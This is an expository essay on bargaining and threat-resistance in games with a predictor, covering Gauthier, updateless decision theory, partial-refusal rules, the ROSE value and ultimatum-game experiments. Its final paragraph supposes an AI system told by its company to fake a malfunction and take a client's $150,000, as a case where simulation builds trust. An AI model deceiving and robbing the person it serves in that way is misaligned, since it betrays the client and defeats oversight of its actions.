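In the philosopher David Gauthier's theory, a constrained maximiser passes up the gain from cheating when dealing with people who will do the same. The constrained maximiser is better off for this if people can partly see what others are disposed to do, which Gauthier called being translucent, and cooperate only with those they expect to reciprocate. In the 1980s Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it, and he applied this to threats as well as assurances.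 On that view, a predictor that had good reason to adopt the refusal policy also acts rationally when it refuses a 9.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, tests Gauthier's earlier view with two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller" and regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", which should make threats pointless. But in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's view, it is rational to keep the coconut, even though the second person knows both will die.

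Gauthier gave up that conclusion in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he asks whether a person who carries out a plan still does better than if they had never adopted it. Assurances can pass this test, but failed threats cannot.

Gauthier's revised theory supports keeping the assurance but not carrying out the threat, which is the part of the policy that needs support. In Chicken, if the policy has persuaded the other driver to swerve, the predictor gets 3 by keeping its assurance. Without the policy, the other driver would have gone straight and the predictor would have got 2, so it should keep its word. If the other driver goes straight despite the policy, carrying out the threat earns 0, which is less than the 2 the predictor would have got with no policy, so it should swerve. In the demand game, keeping the assurance costs nothing. Refusing a demand for $9 earns nothing, while having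 no policy would have earned a dollar, so the predictor should accept the demand.

Even the case for cooperative dispositions may be narrower than Gauthier supposed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds that the case depends on how translucent the players are. He also argues that it may apply only to one rational person who enters a population of simple rule-followers. That condition also matters for commitments to refuse bad terms, since an opponent who can choose a disposition may choose to ignore threats.

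Updateless decision theory gives the predictor firmer support for refusing. Soares and Fallenstein name Gauthier's 1994 article as a forerunner, but their agent violates his revised test by refusing to pay the blackmailer even after seeing that the virus is loose, when paying would save it at least $50 million. They explain that the agent in a sense acts as if it cannot tell whether it is really seeing the virus or exists only in the blackmailer's forecast. If it is in the forecast, refusing prevents the blackmail.

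They also argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing a policy, because it can choose the policy of reacting to each observation as it comes if that is best. An agent that always reacts cannot imitate one that holds to a policy. By this reasoning, a predictor that had adopted the best policy would refuse a 9 even with no bet or audience to hold it to its word. But the best policy includes refusing only if that changes what people write.

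### Whether the human's number depends on the policy

The human can't forecast what the predictor will do, and so may not know that it has a policy of refusing bad terms. In that case the human still writes 9, and the policy costs the predictor a dollar and gains it nothing. The human doesn't have to announce a commitment, because the predictor will foresee it. One commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compares the demand game to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Another imagines God making the proposal to someone who has resolved to reject anything below $9. God foresees this, offers $9 and keeps $1. An ordinary proposer who didn't know about the resolution would offer less and get nothing.

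A popular piece of advice about bargaining is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* treats it as a common mistake to think this solves bargaining problems. According to the essay, it does so only if virtually everybody adopts the same policy or if the opponent chooses a best response to it. The fair player avoids adapting to the opponent's policy for fear of exploitation, and the opponent may refuse to adapt for the same reason.

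Whether the human stops writing 9 therefore depends largely on where their belief about strong predictors came from. If it came from experience, refusals will eventually change it, but the predictor that refuses first bears the loss, while much of the benefit goes to predictors that meet later humans. If the human worked it out, as Wei Dai supposes, a better understanding of what predictors gain from adopting policies could lead to a different answer. A human who picked up the belief as a rumour and never examines it will write 9 whatever predictors do.

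Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of the blackmail case, "retro blackmail", that raises a similar problem of timing. The blackmailer obtains the agent's original source code before the agent can modify itself. An agent that considers only the effects of its acts sees no benefit in binding itself to refuse, because the blackmailer's forecast depends on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect. In some models of the case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification. An updateless agent binds itself, because it reasons that anyone who studies the old code will foresee this.

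This works because the blackmailer derives the forecast from the agent's own code. The human in the demand game has no code to study, only a general belief about how such predictors decide. A predictor's choice of policy can influence that belief only to the extent that the belief tracks how they actually decide. The essay on rationalist confusions doubts that such links are strong even between highly capable AI systems. Two systems may share a decision theory as an ideal and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. The link seems weaker still when a human has only a vague idea of how the predictor works.

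People expect some refusals from one another, which is probably why the players in Poulsen's experiment demanded much less than theory allowed when they knew their opponent would look. It is less clear whether they would expect refusals from an opponent famous for calculation, and the human in the story evidently does not.

### Making the policy known

If the human does not already expect the predictor to refuse demands above 5, the predictor has to change that belief. It could announce its policy, but a predictor that secretly intends to give way gains just as much from the announcement, because a human who believes it writes 5 instead of 9, which is worth $4 to either kind of predictor. The human therefore learns little from hearing it. An announcement is more credible if the speaker would lose a reputation by backing down. Schelling notes that this requires publicity, because outsiders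 have to know what the speaker first demanded and what it finally accepted.

Spending money conspicuously doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose that the predictor burns $3 in front of the human, who is impressed and writes 5. Whether or not it would have refused a 9, the predictor ends up with $2 instead of $1. Any display that costs less than $4 is worthwhile for both kinds of predictor, so the human can't use it to distinguish them. A signal has to cost more for a predictor that gives way than for one that refuses. Schelling's bet does this, because a predictor that keeps to its policy never pays the forfeit.

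Actual refusals are more convincing. Myerson observes that a nation may use force over a minor provocation to show that it is willing to fight. Refusing a 9 costs the predictor $1, but each later human who writes 5 instead of 9 brings it $4 more, enough to cover four refusals. The predictor loses this incentive to refuse if nobody learns of the refusals or if no further games will follow. A witness who sees both players leave with nothing may also wrongly conclude that the predictor failed to foresee the 9.

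Myerson would want independent observers to judge whether a player has kept its word, because sympathetic but neutral parties can be expected to give an honest opinion in public and adversaries cannot. He also warns that no finite set of words fully captures what a threat or promise is meant to cover, so an opponent may comply with the wording and still do something just as harmful as what the threat or promise was meant to prevent. Most real negotiations have this problem, although a rule about whole numbers does not.

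A third party who enforces the commitment may accept payment to release the person bound by it. In Schelling's example, the seller can offer the holder of the bet a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. The holder would collect nothing from that sale and so has reason to take the money. A human who wanted to write 9 could make the same kind of offer to the holder of the predictor's bet. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that buying them all off costs too much. He also imagines firms whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

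If the human could read the predictor's source code, they could check the policy directly. The essay on rationalist confusions describes programs that read each other's code and make conditional commitments. The classic example cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. This requires no unusual decision theory, because reading code is an ordinary causal process. But if each program fully simulates the other to see how it responds, they fall into an infinite regress (LaVictoire et al., 2014).

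The human could avoid the regress by reading only the response policy, which doesn't depend on how the human reasons. They would still have to trust that this code is the code running and that no other part of the program can override it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* discusses an assurance that is harder to check, a promise not to demand more from an opponent who agrees to a procedure for avoiding conflict. To verify it, the opponent would have to know what the other side would have demanded if it had believed something different.

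A predictor whose reasoning is too advanced for the human to check could deliberately reason more simply. Formally, each player reasons within a theory, which is a set of axioms and rules for proving things. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. If the weaker player can't prove that the stronger player's theory is sound, the stronger player can restrict itself, for this one decision, to a theory that the weaker player can prove sound. The weaker player can then accept the stronger player's conclusions, provided that it knows about the restriction. It can learn of the restriction by simulating the stronger player, if the stronger player imposes the restriction early enough in its computation for the weaker player to simulate it up to that point.

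In the demand game, the predictor would adopt the refusal policy in a short opening computation, before it simulated the human. The human would work through that computation, find the policy and write 5. This fails if the human doesn't check, or if the predictor can reconsider the policy once it is using its full powers. The predictor also needs some reason to think there is a weaker player who can follow the opening computation, since otherwise it would restrict itself without influencing anyone.

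Keeping reasoning simple can also make decisions worse. *Limits to Legibility* gives the example of a Go grandmaster who becomes a much weaker player by choosing only the moves that are easiest to justify to an onlooker. The rule for the demand game is so short that a predictor would lose almost nothing by stating it plainly. But where fair terms are hard to work out, a predictor that used only arguments its opponent could follow might settle on worse terms.

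### Opponents who cannot hear the threat

Some opponents will write 9 however well the predictor advertises its policy. Schelling remarks that a threat of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary who is "too unintelligent to comprehend it" or too weak to control the people he represents. The second case includes a human who understands the policy but has to write the number that a distant committee chose last week.

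Schelling points out that a negotiator can also gain from being unable to receive messages, provided the other side knows this, because the negotiator then cannot be deterred by news of the other side's commitment. A human who expects the predictor to announce a refusal policy therefore has a reason to leave before the announcement. The predictor will foresee that the human has not heard it, and must then choose between accepting $1 and getting nothing.

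Parfit's threat-ignorer gets the same result without leaving the room. This person has resolved never to let a threat influence them, and a predictor can see that resolution as easily as a closed door. They hear the threat, believe it and write 9 anyway. They lose $5 if the predictor refuses, but they expect most people who make threats to notice the resolution and stop bothering them.

A predictor with good foresight could give way only to people whom its policy cannot influence. This saves the predictor a dollar in any single game. But it also rewards people for being impossible to influence, since they get $9 while those who respond to the policy get $5. Anyone who could choose would then have reason to stop responding to it.

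### When refusal pays

Suppose a share *f* of opponents write 9 regardless, and the rest learn of the policy and write 5. A predictor that always refuses high demands gets nothing from the first group and $5 from each of the others, an average of 5(1 − *f*). A predictor that everybody expects to give way faces a 9 every time and gets $1. Refusal is therefore better when 5(1 − *f*) > 1, or when *f* is below 0.8.

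| Share who write 9 regardless | Average from refusing | Average from always giving way |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.00 |
| 80% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $1.00 |

The threshold is high because the predictor loses little by refusing. Even if half of all opponents ignore the policy, refusing earns the predictor two and a half times as much as giving way. But each refusal destroys the whole $10, so at *f* = 0.5 the two players together average $5 a game, half of what they would share if the predictor always gave way.

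Chicken leaves less room for drivers who ignore the commitment, because a predictor that gives way already gets 2. If a share *f* of drivers go straight regardless and the others swerve, the policy of matching the other driver's move averages 3(1 − *f*), which beats 2 only if *f* is below one third. If a crash gave each driver −10 instead of 0, the average would be 3 − 13*f*, and the policy would beat giving way only if fewer than about 8 percent of drivers ignored it. The more destructive a crash is, the surer the predictor needs to be that almost every driver will respond to the policy.

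The same arithmetic applies to making exceptions. A predictor who gives way to people who can't be reached and refuses everyone else earns 5 − 4*f* on average, compared with 5 − 5*f* for refusing everyone. At *f* = 0.2, that is $4.20 instead of $4.00. If the exception encourages enough people to stop listening that *f* rises to 0.25, the gain disappears. Above 0.25, the predictor would have done better to refuse everyone from the start.

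A predictor has to estimate *f* before it adopts the policy. It can lose as much as $4 a game by wrongly giving way, but at most $1 by wrongly refusing. When it is unsure, it therefore has reason to try refusing, at least in the demand game, where a crash costs so little. It may not need to refuse every 9, since a human who expects refusal most of the time already does better by writing 5.

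## Refusing unfair demands only some of the time

A predictor that refuses every demand for $9 punishes the human more than it needs to. The human can get $5 by asking for it, so demanding $9 is not worthwhile if it earns less than $5 on average. If the predictor accepts the demand with probability *a*, the human averages 9*a* dollars, which is less than $5 when *a* is below 5/9. The predictor can therefore accept slightly more than half of all demands for $9 and still give the human a reason to ask for $5.

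### The rule for the demand game

The same calculation works for any demand *m* above 5. The human averages *m* times the acceptance rate, so the predictor keeps that average just below 5 by accepting with a probability slightly below 5/*m*. It accepts by writing 10 − *m* and refuses by writing 5. The predictor's own average is then slightly below (10 − *m*) × 5/*m*.

| Human demands | Predictor accepts just under | Human averages just under | Predictor averages about | Predictor gets by always giving way |
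|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $1 |

A predictor that always refused these demands would get nothing from them. Refusing only some of the time saves it the most against a demand for 6, where the two sides are close to agreement.

The reasoning goes back to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They score 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always betray each other. One program offers a deal that would give it 14 and the other 9. The other program would score one point more by accepting than it would from mutual betrayal, but Yudkowsky thinks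 it should refuse, because otherwise anyone who read its code would offer it only that deal.

He would still accept some unfair terms. Suppose the opponent honestly believes it deserves 13 to the program's 11. If they settle on 11 for the opponent and 10 for the program, both do better than the 8 they would get without a deal. But the opponent gets less than the 12 it could have had on equal terms, so it gains nothing from its self-serving view of fairness.

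This solution needs a deal that gives the human something between $6 and nothing, but once the human has written 6 in the demand game, no number the predictor can write will produce one. If the predictor refuses at random some of the time, the human gets an in-between amount on average. Yudkowsky added this step later in *planecrash*, a long work of fiction in which children learn the rule by dividing 12 sweets. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, restates it for a division of $10 and extends it to threats in general.

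The predictor has to accept a demand for *m* dollars with a probability below 5/*m*, because at exactly 5/*m* the human would earn as much on average from demanding $9 as from demanding $5. The story passage in *Probabilistic Negotiation* also recommends a wider margin for larger demands, so that demanding $7 earns less than demanding $6. It adds that the aim is not to retaliate, since a bad offer may be an honest mistake. A wide margin costs the predictor little when the demand is large. If the human demands $9, each percentage point off the acceptance rate costs the predictor one cent and the human nine. Accepting half the time would earn the predictor an average of 50 cents, compared with 56 at a rate of 5/9, and would leave the human with an average of $4.50.

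One commenter on Samin's post suggested that the predictor accept each demand with a probability equal to the share it is offered. An even split is then the most profitable demand, as it should be. But the predictor would accept a demand for 6 only 40 percent of the time, and would refuse even fair demands half the time.

### Opponents who demand 9 regardless

Suppose a share *f* of opponents write 9 whatever the predictor does, and the rest know the rule and write 5. The predictor then averages 5(1 − *f*) + (5/9)*f*. This is more than the $1 it gets by always giving way if *f* is below about 0.9, whereas refusing every 9 beats giving way only if *f* is below 0.8. If half of all opponents are unresponsive, the predictor averages $2.78 a game, compared with $2.50 from refusing every 9, and the two players together average $7.78 instead of $5.

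Making exceptions for people the predictor cannot influence gives others a reason to become unresponsive too. Partial refusal also avoids this problem, because at *f* = 0.2 unresponsive people average slightly less than $5, instead of the $9 they average with exceptions. The predictor earns $4.11, slightly less than the $4.20 it earns by making exceptions.

For this reason Samin would apply the rule even to a stone with "Threat" written on it. Refusing a real stone costs the predictor 44 cents a game. Refusing is worthwhile only if some of the stones are there because somebody expected the predictor to give way.

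A commenter objected that a driver who sees a boulder rolling down the road should obviously swerve. Samin agreed, because swerving for a natural boulder does not bring more boulders, but he would refuse to swerve for one that somebody had rolled to make drivers swerve. Another commenter gave the example of a bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. The bank would repossess anyway to recover its money, so the owner cannot discourage it by refusing to pay. To use the rule well, a predictor therefore has to ask why its opponent is making the demand, and the opponent may try to hide the reason. One way, mentioned in the same discussion, is to send a representative who has no authority to negotiate.

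### How much risk Chicken requires

In Chicken, the predictor refuses by going straight, and it can choose the probability of a crash. Let *r* be the probability that it goes straight when it foresees the predicted player going straight. That player then averages 4(1 − *r*) by going straight.

If the predictor always swerves when the other driver swerves, that driver gets 3 by swerving and does worse by going straight once *r* exceeds 1/4. If the predictor instead goes straight when the other driver swerves, that driver gets only 2 by swerving, and *r* has to exceed 1/2 to deter them from going straight. The predictor can therefore halve the crash risk it needs to threaten by assuring the other driver that it will swerve if they do. When a stubborn driver goes straight anyway, the predictor averages about 1.5 with this assurance and about 1 without it.

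A selfish predictor may still prefer to withhold the assurance. If a share *f* of drivers go straight regardless, it averages about 3 − 1.5*f* with the assurance and 4 − 3*f* without it. As long as *f* is below two thirds, both are better than the 2 it gets by giving way, and it earns more without the assurance. This assumes that *f* is the same in both cases, which seems unlikely. A driver who can get only 2 by swerving has the same complaint as a predictor that faces a demand for 9, and may refuse for the same reason. If 10 percent of drivers go straight regardless when they have the assurance, the predictor loses by withholding it once doing so raises that share above about 38 percent.

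Partial refusal matters more when a crash is worse. If each driver loses 10 in a crash, a much lower probability of refusal is enough to deter people. With the assurance, *r* need only exceed 1/14, or about 7 percent. The policy then beats giving way as long as fewer than about 54 percent of drivers are stubborn. For a predictor that always matches the other driver's move, that limit is about 8 percent.

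Samin works through a harsher case, in which a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, a driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other gives way, and a crash means a loss of 100. The other driver can give way 97 percent of the time and still make stubbornness unprofitable, because the stubborn driver then averages 1.85, slightly less than the fair 2. Threats that leave something to chance have a long history in nuclear strategy, where it is hard to control such a small risk.

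### Honest disagreement about what is fair

A flat refusal is most wasteful when the two sides nearly agree. Suppose the human sincerely believes $6 is their fair share, perhaps because they need the money more, and the predictor believes in an even split. If the predictor refuses every demand above $5, the two players lose the whole $10 in every game over a $1 difference. Under the rule, they lose it in slightly more than one game in six. The human averages just under $5 and the predictor about $3.33, so neither has rewarded the other for holding a different standard.

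Yudkowsky describes a way for both sides to make such allowances at once. Each prepares a list of deals that starts with what it considers fair and gets gradually worse for both players, but with its own payoff falling faster. A list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the player's own payoff first. Unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed, the two lists should meet before the players end up with no deal.

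One commenter proposed a less wasteful compromise, in which each player gets what the other considers that player's fair share. In the example, the human would get the $5 the predictor thinks they deserve, and the predictor would get the $4 the human thinks it deserves. This wastes $1, compared with an average of $1.67 under the rule. Neither player can gain by exaggerating, because each player's view affects only what the other receives.

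The objection to this compromise is that players lose nothing by exaggerating their fair share, even though they gain nothing. A player who doesn't care what the other gets may as well claim that the other deserves nothing, and a slightly spiteful player would prefer to. Yudkowsky adds that if a few opponents will accept a skewed standard of fairness, and players lose nothing by skewing it with the rest, everyone has a reason to skew it. Two people with opposite biases then destroy a lot of value when they meet.

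The margin in the rule has to be wide enough to prevent this. Suppose one predictor in ten accepts any demand and the human cannot tell which. The other nine must then refuse more often to keep the average earnings from a $9 demand below $5. They can accept it no more than about 51 percent of the time, instead of 56 percent.

*Cooperative Oracles*, a later attempt to formalise the 2013 idea, gives each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. It allows for any number of players but takes the fair sets as given, just as Yudkowsky assumed that the players already had a "magical" definition of the fair outcome.

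### The ROSE value

Later work on threat-resistant bargaining tries to derive the fair outcome from the game itself. An earlier solution, the CoCo value, gives each player what it would get if talks failed, plus an equal share of the gains from agreement. A player can therefore get more by planning to do more damage if talks fail. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* objects that a player would plan such damage only because it knew the other side would give in.

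The ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", starts from the first-mover advantage instead. Suppose two players can pay each other and one of them has the initiative. That player fixes a move, expects the other to make the best response, and offers just enough money to get the other to do whatever maximises their combined payoff. The player with the initiative keeps the most it can extract this way, and the other gets the rest. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff when both are equally likely to have the initiative.

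In Chicken, the player with the initiative goes straight and gets 4 while the other gets 2, so the average is 3 each. In the demand game, the player with the initiative can take almost all of the $10, so the average is $5 each. The fair outcome therefore doesn't depend on which player foresees the other.

The ROSE value is also closely related to partial refusal. Suppose each player treats the order in which it has the initiative as fair, and refuses often enough that the other earns no more than it would under that order. In Chicken, each would hold the other to 2. With 2 each as their fallback and 6 available between them, they divide the extra 2 equally, which again gives 3 each. The refusals set the starting point for bargaining, and the players need not carry them out if they reach agreement.

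The ROSE value stays the same if a player acquires a button that destroys part of the other's payoff whatever the two of them do. The damage lowers the total by as much as it lowers what the other player would settle for, so the player with the button can extract no more than before. A threat to do damage only if the other player refuses to give in can still raise a player's share, but in proportion to what the threat gains that player, not to the harm it would do. Where players cannot pay each other, a game may also have several ROSE outcomes, and the players can disagree about which to choose.

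### How people respond to low offers

Economists have used the ultimatum game to test people's willingness to refuse. In this game, a responder can only accept or reject the proposer's offer. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a review of such experiments, proposers offer 40 percent of the money on average, and most responders reject offers of 20 percent or less.

*Moral Emotions and Social Economic Games in Paranoia* reports acceptance rates for seven offer sizes, so we can compare them with the rule. The third column gives the acceptance rate above which a proposer would earn more from that offer than from an even split that the responder was sure to accept. The last column multiplies the actual acceptance rate by what the proposer keeps.

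| Share offered to the responder | Responders accepting | Highest rate that removes the gain | Proposer's average share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 100% | 49.4% |
| 40% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 48.8% |
| 35% | 60.2% | 76.9% | 39.1% |
| 30% | 58.2% | 71.4% | 40.8% |
| 25% | 44.8% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 20% | 38.2% | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| 10% | 27.3% | 55.6% | 24.6% |

Responders refused offers of 40 percent at very close to the rate the rule requires. They refused lower offers more often than they needed to, so a proposer who tried to keep 90 percent of the money would have ended up with about a quarter of it on average. An even split was slightly more profitable for the proposer than any other offer.

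These averages come from one small study and combine cases where the proposer had contributed more to the money, the responder had, or both had contributed equally. Responders accepted 69 percent of offers when the proposer had contributed more and 52 percent when contributions were equal. They evidently judged fairness by more than the size of the offer.

*Money talks* found fewer refusals. Its participants rejected 47 percent of offers of a fifth of the money and 5 percent of even splits. They rejected 56 percent of the unfair offers when the stakes were low and 38 percent when the stakes were higher, almost exactly the 37.5 percent that the rule requires. They also rejected proposals from people about twice as often as proposals from computers (34 percent compared with 18 percent).

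People seem to care what else the proposer could have done. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, participants rejected an 8–2 split more often when the proposer could have offered 5–5 than when the only alternative was to keep all 10. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* likewise notes that people accept $2 out of $10 far more readily if they know the proposer could not have offered more. Samin draws roughly the same distinction between a natural boulder and one that somebody has rolled.

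The refusals also do not look like beginners' mistakes. Cooper and Dutcher (2011), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, combined data from seven papers in which people played repeatedly against changing opponents. With experience, responders became more likely to reject low offers and to accept high ones.

The evidence does not show that individuals refuse at random. If 38 percent of people always accept a fifth of the money and 62 percent always reject it, the average is the same as if each person accepted it at random 38 percent of the time. A proposer who meets a stranger faces the same odds either way and has the same reason to be fair. But a proposer who could foresee the smallest offer each person would accept would offer exactly that amount and never be refused. To get a fair offer from such a proposer, people would have to reject anything below a fair share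 or actually refuse low offers at random.

### What can go wrong

A human who has never heard of the rule still writes 9, and the predictor averages 56 cents instead of a dollar. Partial refusal is also harder to learn from experience than flat refusal. Somebody who sees the predictor accept a 9 may conclude that it gives way. Even after 100 such demands, an observer's estimate of the acceptance rate will typically be off by about five percentage points, enough to confuse a rate of 55 percent, at which a 9 earns $4.95 on average, with one of 60 percent, at which it earns $5.40. A predictor that can't show people its policy therefore has to refuse more often than one that can.

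People also have to trust the draw. Once the predictor has foreseen a 9, it would rather accept, so it is tempted to announce that the draw came out in the human's favour. If it had promised to refuse every 9, a single acceptance would show that it had broken its promise, but when it refuses only some of the time, an acceptance could be the true result of the draw. To earn trust, the predictor could let somebody else make the draw in public, provided that the human doesn't learn the result before writing a number. A commenter on Samin's post suggested publishing statistics on how one has acted in similar situations, which would work for a predictor that plays many games but not for one facing a single dangerous threat.

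The calculation fails if a refused player gets another chance. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't deter buyers who can go next door and get the same offer again. If the human could move on to another predictor after each refusal without losing anything, they could keep demanding 9 until one accepted, which would take fewer than two attempts on average. This would not work if every predictor always refused a demand for 9.

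A second offer from the same player causes a similar problem. Suppose a responder rejects half of all 9–1 offers but accepts an even split afterwards. The proposer can open with 9–1 and offer 5–5 if refused, which gives it an average of 7 and the responder 3. One remedy raised in Samin's discussion is to reject every offer until the proposer has clearly reached its last one, and apply the rule only then. One commenter replied that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as having tried their alternatives and found them worse than expected. A responder who cannot distinguish this from a bargaining tactic will either lose some good deals or remain open to exploitation.

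The predictor can set the acceptance rate only if it knows what the other player would gain. Shlomi gives an example on LessWrong of a trade that could fairly bring both sides $10, where one side insists on terms worth $15 to itself and $4 to the other. The right acceptance rate is just under two thirds. Shlomi adds that people can manipulate any bargaining method that leaves no gains unclaimed by lying about what they value. If the side that really gains $15 claims to gain only $11, the other will accept about nine times in ten, and the unfair terms will bring the liar more than $10 on average. Samin advises people who know nothing about the other side's payoffs not to give in at all, which brings back all the losses of flat refusal.

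Somebody also has to decide what counts as fair, and the method works for any choice. If the predictor considered $2 a fair share for the human, it could accept each higher demand *m* with a probability just below 2/*m*, and a human who knew this and cared only about money would demand $2. If the human thought $8 was fair and refused to ask for less, the predictor would accept about one demand in four, and both players would lose the $10 in the other three.

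Samin expects refusals to be rare because players who understand the rule have no reason to make excessive demands, but this holds only if they also agree on what is excessive. He thinks that children who play together may reasonably adjust their idea of fairness when others keep rejecting their offers, but that adults dealing with strangers probably should not, since an opponent could then shift their standard by rejecting more. A human who sincerely believes their fair share is $6 and a predictor that sincerely believes it is $5 will therefore keep losing the $10 about once every six games.

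## Randomising so as not to be predicted

A predictor that refuses unfair demands at random can announce its odds of refusing, because those odds make unfair demands unprofitable. Game theorists more often recommend randomising to stop an opponent from foreseeing a move. Whether that helps depends on the game and on which player randomises.

### Where private randomness protects a player

In matching pennies, a private coin toss is enough to protect a player from a better predictor. Randomising works the same way in rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each move with probability one third wins, loses and draws equally often whatever the opponent does, so an opponent who learns the probabilities gains nothing. An opponent can exploit any other mix. If a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the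 rounds and loses a quarter.

Randomising helps only if the opponent cannot foresee the draw. Scott Garrabrant made this point in a comment on cousin_it's *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014). He imagined himself as a deterministic program, with Omega putting a dollar in whichever of two boxes it foresaw he would not pick. He could never win without an outside source of randomness, because Omega could work through his reasoning first. With a coin whose flip Omega could not foresee, he would find the dollar half the time.

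### Why the predicted player should stay predictable in Chicken

Suppose the predicted player in Chicken uses a private random draw to go straight with probability *s*, instead of always going straight. A predictor that knows *s* but not the result of the draw swerves only if *s* is above one third, the same threshold as for a predictor that doubts its forecast. If the predictor swerves, the predicted player averages 3 + *s*. If *s* is below one third, the predictor goes straight and the predicted player averages 2 − 2*s*.

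| Chance that the predicted player goes straight | Their average if the predictor foresees the draw | Their average if the predictor knows only the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| 75% | 3.50 | 3.75 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The predicted player does best by going straight every time, whatever the predictor can see, and then has nothing to hide. If the player goes straight only some of the time, hiding each round's move can help or hurt. A player who goes straight 50 percent of the time gains half a point from secrecy, because the predictor won't risk going straight even in the rounds when the player is about to swerve. At 25 percent, secrecy loses the player a full point, because the predictor goes straight expecting a swerve, and the two sometimes crash.

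### A predictor that looks away

The predictor has more to gain from ignorance, because its foresight limits its payoff to 2. If it could ignore its forecast, and the predicted player could see this, neither would know the other's move and they would be playing ordinary simultaneous Chicken.

That game has an equilibrium in which both players randomise. A player is willing to randomise only if both moves give the same average payoff, so each player's odds have to make the other indifferent. In Chicken, this happens at the same threshold of one third, so each driver goes straight a third of the time and gets an average payoff of 3 − 1/3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. They crash one time in nine.

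The predictor gets 2.67, up from the 2 it gets by adapting. The predicted player's payoff falls from 4 to 2.67, and the crashes reduce the combined payoff from 6 to 5.33.

The predictor gains more from looking away when a crash is worse. If each driver loses 10 in a crash, the equilibrium chance of going straight drops to 1 in 13, and each driver averages about 2.92. Both are so cautious that they crash in only 1 of 169 games on average.

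The two equilibria without randomness, in which the predictor gets 4 or 2, also remain possible, so looking away doesn't guarantee an improvement. The human may still go straight and expect the predictor to swerve. But always swerving guarantees the predictor at least 2, which is as much as it got by adapting, and it risks a crash only if it goes straight.

The demand game has a wider range of possible outcomes. Two players who cannot see each other's numbers may both write 5. They could also play an equilibrium where each writes 1 with probability 1/9 and 9 otherwise. They would then average a dollar each and lose the whole $10 in 79 percent of games. We can't tell from theory alone which to expect, but in Poulsen's experiment most A players demanded exactly half once B had openly declined to look.

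### Proving that one did not look

A computer told Poulsen's players whether their opponent would look, so they didn't have to trust the opponent. Without such a computer, a predictor has to convince the human that it won't look, and it has a reason to cheat. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, the human swerves two times in three. A predictor that secretly looked could go straight whenever the human swerved and swerve otherwise, earning 10/3 on average instead of 8/3. A human who suspects this will go straight every time, reducing the predictor's payoff to 2 again.

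A high cost of forecasting would reassure the human that the predictor hasn't forecast their move. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can, at a cost, simulate another to learn what they will do. It shows that an equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium exactly when simulation costs at least as much as the simulator would gain from it. For the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, that threshold is 2/3. If everybody knows that a forecast would cost the predictor more than this, the predictor doesn't need to prove that it hasn't made one. Convincing others of this is hardest for a predictor with a low forecasting cost.

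The predictor could also arrange to know too little to forecast the human's move. A go-between might pair it with a human it doesn't know and pass on only the final moves. This works only if the predictor has no other way of learning about the human, who would have to take that on trust too.

A predictor may do well if the human merely cannot tell whether it has bought a forecast. If a forecast costs 0.1, the same framework then allows an equilibrium in which the predictor buys one half the time and otherwise goes straight without one. A human who goes straight gets 4 if the predictor has bought a forecast and 0 if it has not, an average of 2, the same as from swerving. The human goes straight only 5 percent of the time, just often enough to make the forecast worth buying, and the predictor averages 3.8.

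This depends on the human believing that the predictor often acts without a forecast. Whatever a forecast costs, there is still an equilibrium in which the human always goes straight and the predictor always swerves. A predictor already known for foreseeing everything is more likely to end up in that equilibrium.

### Paying to foresee the actual move

Kovařík and colleagues assume that the simulator learns the exact move, including the result of any random draw, and then plays the best response. If somebody pays the simulator to simulate, it always does, and the simulated player becomes the Stackelberg leader. In Chicken, this removes both the equilibrium in which the simulator goes straight and the mixed one, leaving the simulator with a payoff of 2.

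They suggest the change could even be good for the simulator, because they describe the mixed equilibrium as worse for both players than either of the others. That is true in Battle of the Sexes, but in Chicken with the payoffs used here, the mixed equilibrium has a payoff of 8/3, so the simulator can only be worse off without it.

They are mainly interested in games where foresight builds trust. Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage it. If the system cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects to lose her money, so she walks away.

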